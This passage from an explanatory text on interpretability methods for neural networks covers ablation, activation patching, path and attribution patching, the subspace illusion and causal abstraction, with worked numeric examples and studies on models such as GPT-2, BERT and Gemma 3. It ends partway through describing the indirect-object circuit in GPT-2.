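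The example depends on the probe using only one copy. A regularised probe would give two exact copies equal weight, as in the network with unused copies, and projecting out w = (1, 1)/√2 would leave (0, 0). But if one copy is noisier, the probe gives more weight to the cleaner one, and removing the probe's direction leaves some of y.

Jiang also tested two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on these tasks, and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

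relative loss = (intact − ablated) / (intact − chance)

Relative loss is the share of above-chance accuracy that an ablation removes. If accuracy falls from 98% to 74% on a task where guessing gives 50%, the relative loss is 0.5. On parity, removing only the probe's direction from a late layer of Mamba caused almost no loss. Removing the subspace found by INLP caused a relative loss of 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. An analyst who had tested only the probe's direction would have wrongly concluded that Mamba's accuracy did not depend on the information the probe detected.

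The large losses are not surprising, because Jiang erased the answer to the task at layers close to the output. They varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure was usually incomplete. Only 4 of 16 runs with the pretrained models reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, and new probes could still decode parity with an average accuracy of 0.54 in Pythia and 0.64 in Mamba. By the standard of the refit test, some of these runs do not fully establish necessity either.

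Information may remain in a network even when a refitted probe performs at chance. In one run of a small Mamba network, INLP removed 23 directions, and a new probe then reached an accuracy of only 0.514, where chance is 0.5. The network still solved the task as well as before. INLP removes only what linear probes can detect, so information may survive in a nonlinear form.

### When the ablation breaks something else

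The more directions an ablation removes, the more likely it is to damage something other than its target. Jiang's erasure removed 256 of Pythia's 768 directions, a third of the total. On the bracket task, this reduced Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.92, but removing random subspaces of the same size also reduced it by 0.42.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the BERT experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) and found an even more serious problem. INLP needed 765 projections to erase fine-grained parts of speech from vectors with only 768 entries. BERT's accuracy fell to 14.6%, but random projections reduced it to 4.9%. This is no evidence that BERT needs parts of speech, since removing anything on this scale would have ruined its predictions.

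One study compared INLP with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection takes the average activation for each class, such as nouns, and removes the direction from the average of the other classes to this one. It needs one direction per class, which meant 45 in this study. LEACE also uses the labels to choose what to remove, and is proven to leave no linear information about the property. Both methods reduced the accuracy of a probe for parts of speech from about 90% to less than 17%, compared with 13% for always guessing the most common class.

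| Method | Accuracy after erasing parts of speech | After the same number of random projections |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

BERT seems to need part-of-speech information for this task, but erasing it lowers its accuracy by 23 to 29 percentage points, not the 80 estimated with INLP.

A random control shows that the damage depends on which directions the ablation removes, but not that those directions carry only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a control that gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If the missing property caused the damage, this should repair it. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for syntactic dependencies, such as whether a noun is the subject of a verb. The weaker recovery indicates that INLP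 had also removed other useful information.

The value that replaces an ablated component can also degrade the network's performance. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, in which the network loses information about the input, from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers. This value may cause the network to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the information in other components, producing a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

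To limit spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation. It replaces the activation with whichever constant a\* does the least damage:

a\* = argminₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) is its output when the activation is set to a, and L measures how far apart they are. The expectation E is an average over inputs. No other total ablation can do less damage than setting the activation to the best constant. If the replacement is drawn at random, without regard to the input, its expected damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, which cannot be lower than the damage done by the best one. Since the best constant also carries no information about the current input, any extra damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing.

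They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna passed the salt to" with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component on this task, most of the damage that researchers usually measure does not come from missing information. Even the best constant may give later layers some false information, so the share due to spoofing could be higher.

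Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far an ablation pushes a single activation. They use pairs of statements that are identical except that one is true and the other false. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's two values and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one, then setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

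λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the value from the other statement. Suppose a neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Then m is 2 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation gives a dose of −2. This pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement instead of removing its signal. If the values are 3 and 2.8, the dose is −29. The same ablation can therefore range from mild to extreme depending on the input.

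### When later layers compensate

If a behaviour survives an ablation that removes some information, the network may still have been using that information. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* named the phenomenon after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off.

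McGrath and colleagues gave factual prompts to a Chinchilla model with seven billion parameters and ablated one layer at a time by resampling. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the ablation can also alter the outputs of later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later computations.

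In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout was the reason networks learn to compensate.

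A toy example from the same paper shows how self-repair can hide a component's role. The network takes an input u and outputs x + f, where x normally equals u. The backup f is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. With an input of 5, the intact network computes 5 + 0. If x is ablated by setting it to 0, the network computes 0 + 5. The output is still 5, although x supplied all of it in the intact network. Ablating f alone also changes nothing. Only ablating both reduces the output to 0.

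Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They calculate it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was partial on average but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

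The rescaling step alone may have produced 30% of the repair. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10 and a head directly contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the rescaling enlarges this by 2%, the logit is 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output. Zero ablation shrinks the stream especially reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, it did so on every token examined, compared with 91% for resample ablation.

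Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely. They think many components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact network, and they call these components counterweights. Suppose the ablated component contributes 4 to a logit, a counterweight contributes −1 and the rest of the network contributes 2, for a total of 5. If the counterweight responds only to the ablated component, removing that component also removes the counterweight's −1, which leaves 2. The logit falls by 3 instead of 4, even though no new component has become active.

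Their evidence comes from four models with seven to nine billion parameters, which judged statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the gap between the right and wrong verdict. The researchers changed these neurons by measured doses and tested how the contributions of 81 later directions responded. They propose a straight line for each direction:

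contribution = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants and λ is the dose. A counterweight has a negative γ. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switches on at some threshold would not produce a straight line.

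This is good evidence that some self-repair comes from counterweights, but not that all of it does. The experiments used directions chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth, and the main experiments covered only one task. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backup heads in GPT-2 small as dormant until the main heads fail. When the model has to supply the right name, that name's logit normally exceeds its competitor's by 2.57. Removing the three main heads reduces this gap by only 0.28, which gives them a necessity of about 0.11. Removing them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations combined.

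To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the three main heads, and ranked the heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew between the two. This identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating each head only in the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the main heads.

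A component can be both a dormant backup and a counterweight. If its "own" term is 1 and its γ is −1, it contributes nothing in the intact network, where the dose λ is 1, and contributes 1 when λ is 0. It would look dormant before the ablation, even though its contribution follows the same straight line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test this way were counterweights, but the other three did not follow the line.

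Self-repair means that a model can use a component without needing it. GPT-2 small usually succeeds without its three main heads, even though they perform much of the computation when they are present.

### What a large drop and a zero drop justify

If an ablation causes a large drop in performance, researchers can conclude that the behaviour depends on something the ablation changed, at least on the inputs tested. To attribute the drop to specific information, they need to show that a refitted probe can no longer decode that information, that random ablations of the same size do much less damage, and ideally that restoring the information restores the behaviour. They should also try a less disruptive replacement value, since a drop that occurs only under zero ablation may be due to spoofing.

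Information may be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest dividing an ablation's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and on several controls. In the addition example, suppose ablating the activation thought to hold the carry lowers accuracy by 40 points on sums with a carry and by 10 points on sums without one. The ablation's specificity is then 40/50, or 0.8. If it lowered accuracy by 40 points on both, the specificity would be 0.5, and the activation might hold something that all addition requires, such as the digits.

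If an ablation does not lower performance, it shows only that the network can produce the behaviour, on those inputs, without whatever the ablation removed. Elazar and colleagues could tell from BERT's last layer, with 85% accuracy, whether a word started a phrase. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 59% of the time. Erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before, 94.2% after). They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, the same kind of erasure lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

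To claim that a network does not use some information at all, researchers must also rule out self-repair. One way is to hold later components at the values they had in the intact run, so they cannot respond to the ablation. Gong and colleagues did this to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, and removing the three main heads then sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name.

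## Activation patching: what moving an internal state between runs shows

An ablation gives the researcher little control over which information it removes. At the end of "The Colosseum is in", a language model's activations may carry the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that a place name should follow, and setting one activation to zero may remove all three. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend replacing the activation with its value from a similar prompt, to change only the information that differs between the two prompts. For example, a value from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while one from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark.

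### Three runs and one measurement

To find the activations that carry the landmark, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Louvre is in".
3. In the patched run, the prompt is again "The Louvre is in", but the researcher overwrites one activation, such as an MLP's output at the last token, with its value from the clean run.

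The researcher measures some quantity m in all three runs, usually the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and calculates

effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose m is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The effect is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restored three quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change m, and 1 means it restored m to its clean value. Values below 0 and above 1 are also possible.

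Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and token position, and for many pairs of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else. That conclusion can be wrong, because the output may change only when two activations are patched together.

### Copying in both directions

Researchers can also copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary to maintain a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising, their term for copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

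The two tests can disagree about the same activation. Suppose units A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and together determine an output C. They form an OR gate if C is the larger of the two values, because either unit is enough to make C equal 1, and an AND gate if C is the smaller, because both units must then be 1.

| Gate | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
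|---|---|---|
| OR: C = max(A, B) | max(1, 0) = 1, so the behaviour returns | max(0, 1) = 1, so the behaviour survives |
| AND: C = min(A, B) | min(1, 0) = 0, so the behaviour stays absent | min(0, 1) = 0, so the behaviour fails |

A and B are each sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate. A researcher who only used noising on the OR gate, or only denoising on the AND gate, would therefore conclude that neither unit matters. Backup heads work roughly like an OR gate, which is why noising underestimates the importance of the heads they replace.

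If C were the average of A and B, patching in either direction would give A an effect of one half. The results differ only when the effect of A depends on the value of B, which is called an interaction. When A and B are each 0 or 1, max(A, B) equals A + B − AB and min(A, B) equals AB, where the AB term is the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a patching effect generally includes interactions with other components. These grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and are negligible where the network is close to linear between them. An effect of 0.75 may therefore include interactions as well as the component's own contribution.

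Testing both directions can still miss a component. Suppose C is 1 when at least two of three units are 1. Restoring one unit in the corrupted run leaves C at 0, and corrupting one unit in the clean run leaves C at 1. Only patching two units together reveals that any of them matters.

A component can also be sufficient to restore a behaviour when earlier components did most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of all the earlier steps. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues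 that activation patching locates where information starts to affect the behaviour during a run, which may be a component that only passes on or collects what others computed.

### Path patching

Patching a component can affect every later component, so the result doesn't show which route the effect took. Path patching delivers the new value to a single chosen receiver and keeps the other components at their old values. Consider two small networks:

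Network 1: B = 2A, C = B

Network 2: B = A, C = A + B

Changing A from 0 to 1 raises C from 0 to 2 in both networks. To patch only the direct path from A to C, the researcher gives C the new value of A but holds B at 0. C then stays at 0 in the first network, where A affects C only through B, and rises to 1 in the second, where A also affects C directly.

In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring the behaviour back. With noising, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean for the behaviour to survive when the researcher corrupts everything else. Denoising can therefore succeed with a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising everything outside a proposed circuit tests whether the proposal is complete.

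### Attribution patching

Patching many components takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these results at once:

m_patched − m_corrupted ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation, and ∂m/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which m changes with each entry of a, evaluated at the activation's value in the corrupted run. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust parameters, gives the gradient for every activation, so the whole sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

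The estimate is exact if m changes at a constant rate between the two values of a. Otherwise it can be far too low or far too high. Suppose a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. If m = max(0, a − 1), the real patch raises m by 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. If m = min(a, 1), the real patch raises m by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3. Attention can cause underestimates. When a head gives almost all its weight to one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, but a full patch may move the weight to a different token. Estimates are also unreliable when an activation affects m through two routes that nearly cancel, because a small error in the estimate for either route can be larger than the remaining effect.

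Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using gradient-based approximations of patching to speed up the search for important components in large models. Researchers can then patch the highest-ranked components exactly to find any whose effect the gradient overestimated. They should also patch a random sample of the low-ranked ones to check for effects it underestimated.

### How Gemma 3 27B detects its own wrong answers

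*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) combines probes, patching and ablation to study how a language model recognises its own mistakes. Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. A second prompt then showed it each question and its answer, followed by a line break and a request to judge whether the answer was correct (Y) or not (N). It replied Y to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

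A standard measure of how well these replies separate right from wrong answers is the sensitivity d′:

d′ = z(rate of Y for right answers) − z(rate of Y for wrong answers)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A model that replied Y at the same rate to right and wrong answers would have a d′ of 0, whatever that rate was. The rounded rates above give a d′ of 2.05 − 0.47, or about 1.6, and Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67.

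The researchers focused on the line break just after the answer. Its activations cannot depend on the request to judge the answer, which comes later in the prompt. A linear probe on the residual stream there, at layer 30, predicted whether the model would reply Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986. A baseline that combined the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's stated confidence and whether the answer was correct reached 0.908. On wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the baseline 0.715. A classifier that used only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.564 on the full set, so these surface features alone do not explain the probe's performance.

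These probes predict the model's verdict, which is often wrong. Other probes at the same position predicted whether the model could correct itself, but far less accurately. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed when asked again, these probes predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, which is better than chance and above the baseline's 0.475.

To test whether the verdict depends on the activations at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues ran patching experiments on 1,000 questions, for which d′ was 1.17. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which lowered d′ to 0.09. They then restored the clean residual stream at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, an effect of

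(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) = 0.74

They also mean-ablated single positions in uncorrupted prompts, using averages over 200 other trials. Without ablation, d′ was 1.20 in this experiment.

| Position | Highest d′ after restoring its clean state | d′ after ablating it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23, at layer 15 | −0.21, at layer 22 |
| Line break after the answer | 0.89, at layer 30 | Within 0.062 of normal at every layer |
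| First and ninth tokens after the line break | No recovery at any layer | Within 0.03 of normal at every layer |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25, at layer 35 | 0.0, at layers 40 to 60 |

The line break behaves like one input to an OR gate, since it is sufficient to restore most of the sensitivity but not necessary to maintain it. If another position can serve the same function, ablating both should reduce sensitivity by more than the sum of the separate reductions. At layer 27, ablating the answer's last token alone lowered d′ by 0.38, to 0.82, and ablating the line break alone changed it by at most 0.06. Ablating both lowered it by 0.89, to 0.31, about twice the sum of the separate effects.

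Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two positions carry the signal redundantly. Another possible explanation is that later layers rebuild the signal at the line break by reading the answer again, which would be harder with the answer's last token ablated too. Ablating the line break at every layer from 27 onward would help distinguish these explanations. If this lowered d′, the model was probably rebuilding the signal.

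The corruption removed the answer, and the patch restored a vector of 5,376 numbers, but it is also unclear what that vector encodes. It may encode a verdict on the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues believe, or the answer itself, which later layers then compare with the question. The probes support the first reading, because they predict the verdict best at about the layers where patching works. A further test would be to copy the state at the line break from a run in which the model confirmed the answer into a run on an unrelated question. The model should reply Y if the state stores a verdict, and N if it stores the old answer, which would not fit the new question.

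Probes could also predict the verdict from the first and ninth tokens after the line break, but restoring or ablating either one had no effect. A monitoring tool could therefore still use these positions to predict the model's verdict. The experiments changed only one token at a time, so these tokens could still matter together, as in the example with three units.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, gave similar results, although the same corruption lowered its d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this model can judge difficulty from the question alone well enough to detect some errors. Restoring the line break at layer 15 raised d′ to 1.25, recovering 69% of the loss. Ablating both the line break and the last answer token at that layer lowered d′ to 0.45, compared with 0.93 when only the last answer token was ablated.

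### How prompts, metrics and corruptions affect the result

Patching finds only components that process the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find the components that identify the person. It will miss those that make the model name a country, because both prompts activate them equally.

Small changes to the corrupted prompt can change what an experiment measures. In the prompt "After Anna and Tom sat down, Anna passed the salt to", replacing the second "Anna" with "Tom" changes which name is repeated. Replacing it with "Peter" removes the repetition, so patching will also find components that detect repetition itself. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts when testing whether a proposed circuit is complete.

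The metric can also be misleading. Suppose again that the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer favours either answer moves the difference to 0, which counts as an effect of 0.25 even though the patch restored nothing. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this.

Probabilities have a different problem, which is that the same contribution can change them a lot or very little depending on the starting point. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Accuracy doesn't reflect any change too small to alter the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using several metrics, and trust the logit difference most when the results conflict. Kumaran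 and colleagues also measured the difference between the log-probabilities of Y and N, and found the same pattern as with d′.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or corruption method can change the conclusions drawn about the same model. It recommends symmetric token replacement, which swaps words for similar ones. An older method adds random noise to the token vectors, but if the noise is slightly too weak, the model can still give the right answer, leaving little for a patch to restore. The study also found tentative evidence that some corruptions make models behave in ways they never would on real text.

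Even when both prompts are natural, the patched run can contain a combination of activations that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They found similar departures from natural activations with three common intervention methods. These departures are harmless if they don't affect what later layers compute, but they can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs.

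### The subspace illusion

The risk of activating an unused pathway is greater when researchers patch only one direction within an activation. They do this because a whole activation can carry many kinds of information. To patch from run A into run B along a direction v of length 1, they compute

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

This replaces the part of h_B that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output even if the network does not use that direction to carry the information. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output y:

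h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two units that do nothing, adds (2, 2, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The difference in h₁ between the two runs determined the size of the patch, and the patch's h₂ component changed the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that v carries x.

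Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must supply the name that is not repeated. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect on the output. They used it to look for a direction that stores whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and measured how much of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed.

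| What they patched | In the MLP at layer 8 | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix discards. For the residual stream direction, it is the part that the main heads supplying the name do not read in their queries. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly widened the gap. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because they could find effective directions even after replacing the MLP's parameters with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming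 results with other kinds of experiment.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these directions as facts about how networks distribute information, not as illusions. They also object that removing the disconnected part is a poor test because it can reject a correct explanation. In the small network, for example, h₃ does carry the input, but removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

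This number depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, gives an output of 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because what remains of each direction lies along (0, 2, 1). So the test fails to single out h₃ in this network, with or without rescaling. The result for GPT-2's whole MLP activation does not rely on this test, so it is stronger evidence that the MLP direction was misleading.

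Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a null result. They note that a patch can remove half of a logit gap by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the gap in this task averaged about 3.5, so removing 46.7% of it is a shift of roughly 1.6. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for a single component, since three such shifts would reverse the answer.

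*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often searches like DAS exploit unused pathways. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and could be switched off to see which patches relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the hidden pathways when those pathways drove neurons outside their normal range. The share was at most 7% when GPT-2 small chose between "is" and "are", a task where its own signal is strong.

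In the original models, Liu and Chen looked for patches that succeeded only because later neurons left their normal range. They found none among patches of whole activations, the kind Kumaran and colleagues used, and at most 0.8% among ordinary DAS patches. But when they prevented DAS from using the main direction in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes in the "is" or "are" task relied on such neurons. Their check also missed nearly all the patches that succeeded through planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range, detecting at most 2.6% of them.

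## From causal effects to an explanation of how the output is computed

Patching and ablation can show that an activation affects the output. An explanation must also include what the activation represents and how the network uses it to compute the output.

Consider a network that reads three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Suppose that patching a group of its activations, L, changes the answer. A researcher might then make any of these claims:

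- L matters. Changing it changes the output.
- L carries x + y. Overwriting it has the same effect as changing the sum of the first two digits.
- The network first adds x and y, and then adds z to the result.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it. If L holds only x, L matters to the output but does not carry x + y. If L holds x and y separately and the network adds all three digits in one later step, overwriting L has exactly the same effect as changing x + y, even though the network never adds x and y on their own.

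### Testing a network that adds three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain interchange interventions. An interchange intervention is an activation patch whose result an algorithm predicts in advance. Here the algorithm computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
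2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set S to its value on the source input.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite L with its value on the source input.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

With the base (1, 2, 3), the normal output is 6. If the source is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm sets S to 4 + 5 = 9 and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 if L carries x + y.

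This pair of inputs cannot show which two digits L carries, however. Each source digit is larger than the matching base digit by 3, so replacing any two of them gives 12. A source of (4, 7, 9) distinguishes all the possibilities:

| What L carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
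| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 20 |

A full test covers every pair of base and source inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. Even a group of activations with no effect on the output would score 6.7% here, because x + y is the same in both inputs for that share of pairs. Such a group would score much higher in tasks with only two possible answers. For example, it would score 50% if the algorithm predicts that half of all swaps leave the answer unchanged.

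An algorithm that matches the network under all such interventions may be a causal abstraction of it, meaning a simpler description that preserves cause and effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define this formally. The researcher assigns a separate group of activations to each variable of the algorithm and leaves the remaining activations out. A function τ translates the activations in each group into a value of its variable, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm A is an abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

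τ(N after i) = A after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as running the algorithm with the translated intervention. This must hold for the intermediate variables as well as the output. Interchange intervention accuracy measures agreement only on the output, so it is a weaker test.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. In their 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge the logical relation between two sentences containing words such as "every" and "no". A BERT model that got 88% of the test problems right partly matched the steps of a hand-written algorithm for the task, but a network of an older design that got 46% right did not.

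Even a perfect score for S = x + y would not show that the network has added x and y by L, since L might hold them separately. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to distinguish these cases in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It compares five hypotheses at each layer: the three numbers are still separate, one of the three possible pairs has been summed, or all three have been summed. If L holds x and y separately, it should be possible to change x alone by overwriting part of L. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 7, 9), replacing only x would give an output of 9, while replacing x + y would give 14.

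Causal scrubbing, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an explanation by making swaps that should not change the output if the explanation is right. To test whether L carries only x + y, a researcher can run the network on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite L with its value on (3, 0, 8). Both inputs have x + y = 3, so the output should stay at 6. If L carried y + z instead, the output would change to 9. Erik Jenner and co-authors compared this method with interchange interventions in a post on the Alignment Forum, and found that each can accept explanations the other rejects. Causal scrubbing accepts the uninformative explanation that every component matters and all its information is relevant, because that explanation permits no swaps. It also compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But it is stricter in that it treats each path through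 the network separately and can send different inputs down different paths. Both methods check only the output, so both can accept an explanation with invented intermediate steps that do not affect the output.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

An explanation of a language model is usually a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour, but other forms are possible. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that grouped a network's internal states into a few kinds and described the network as a machine that moves between them as it processes its input.

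Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed an influential circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small. They suggest that the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as follows:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard the name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

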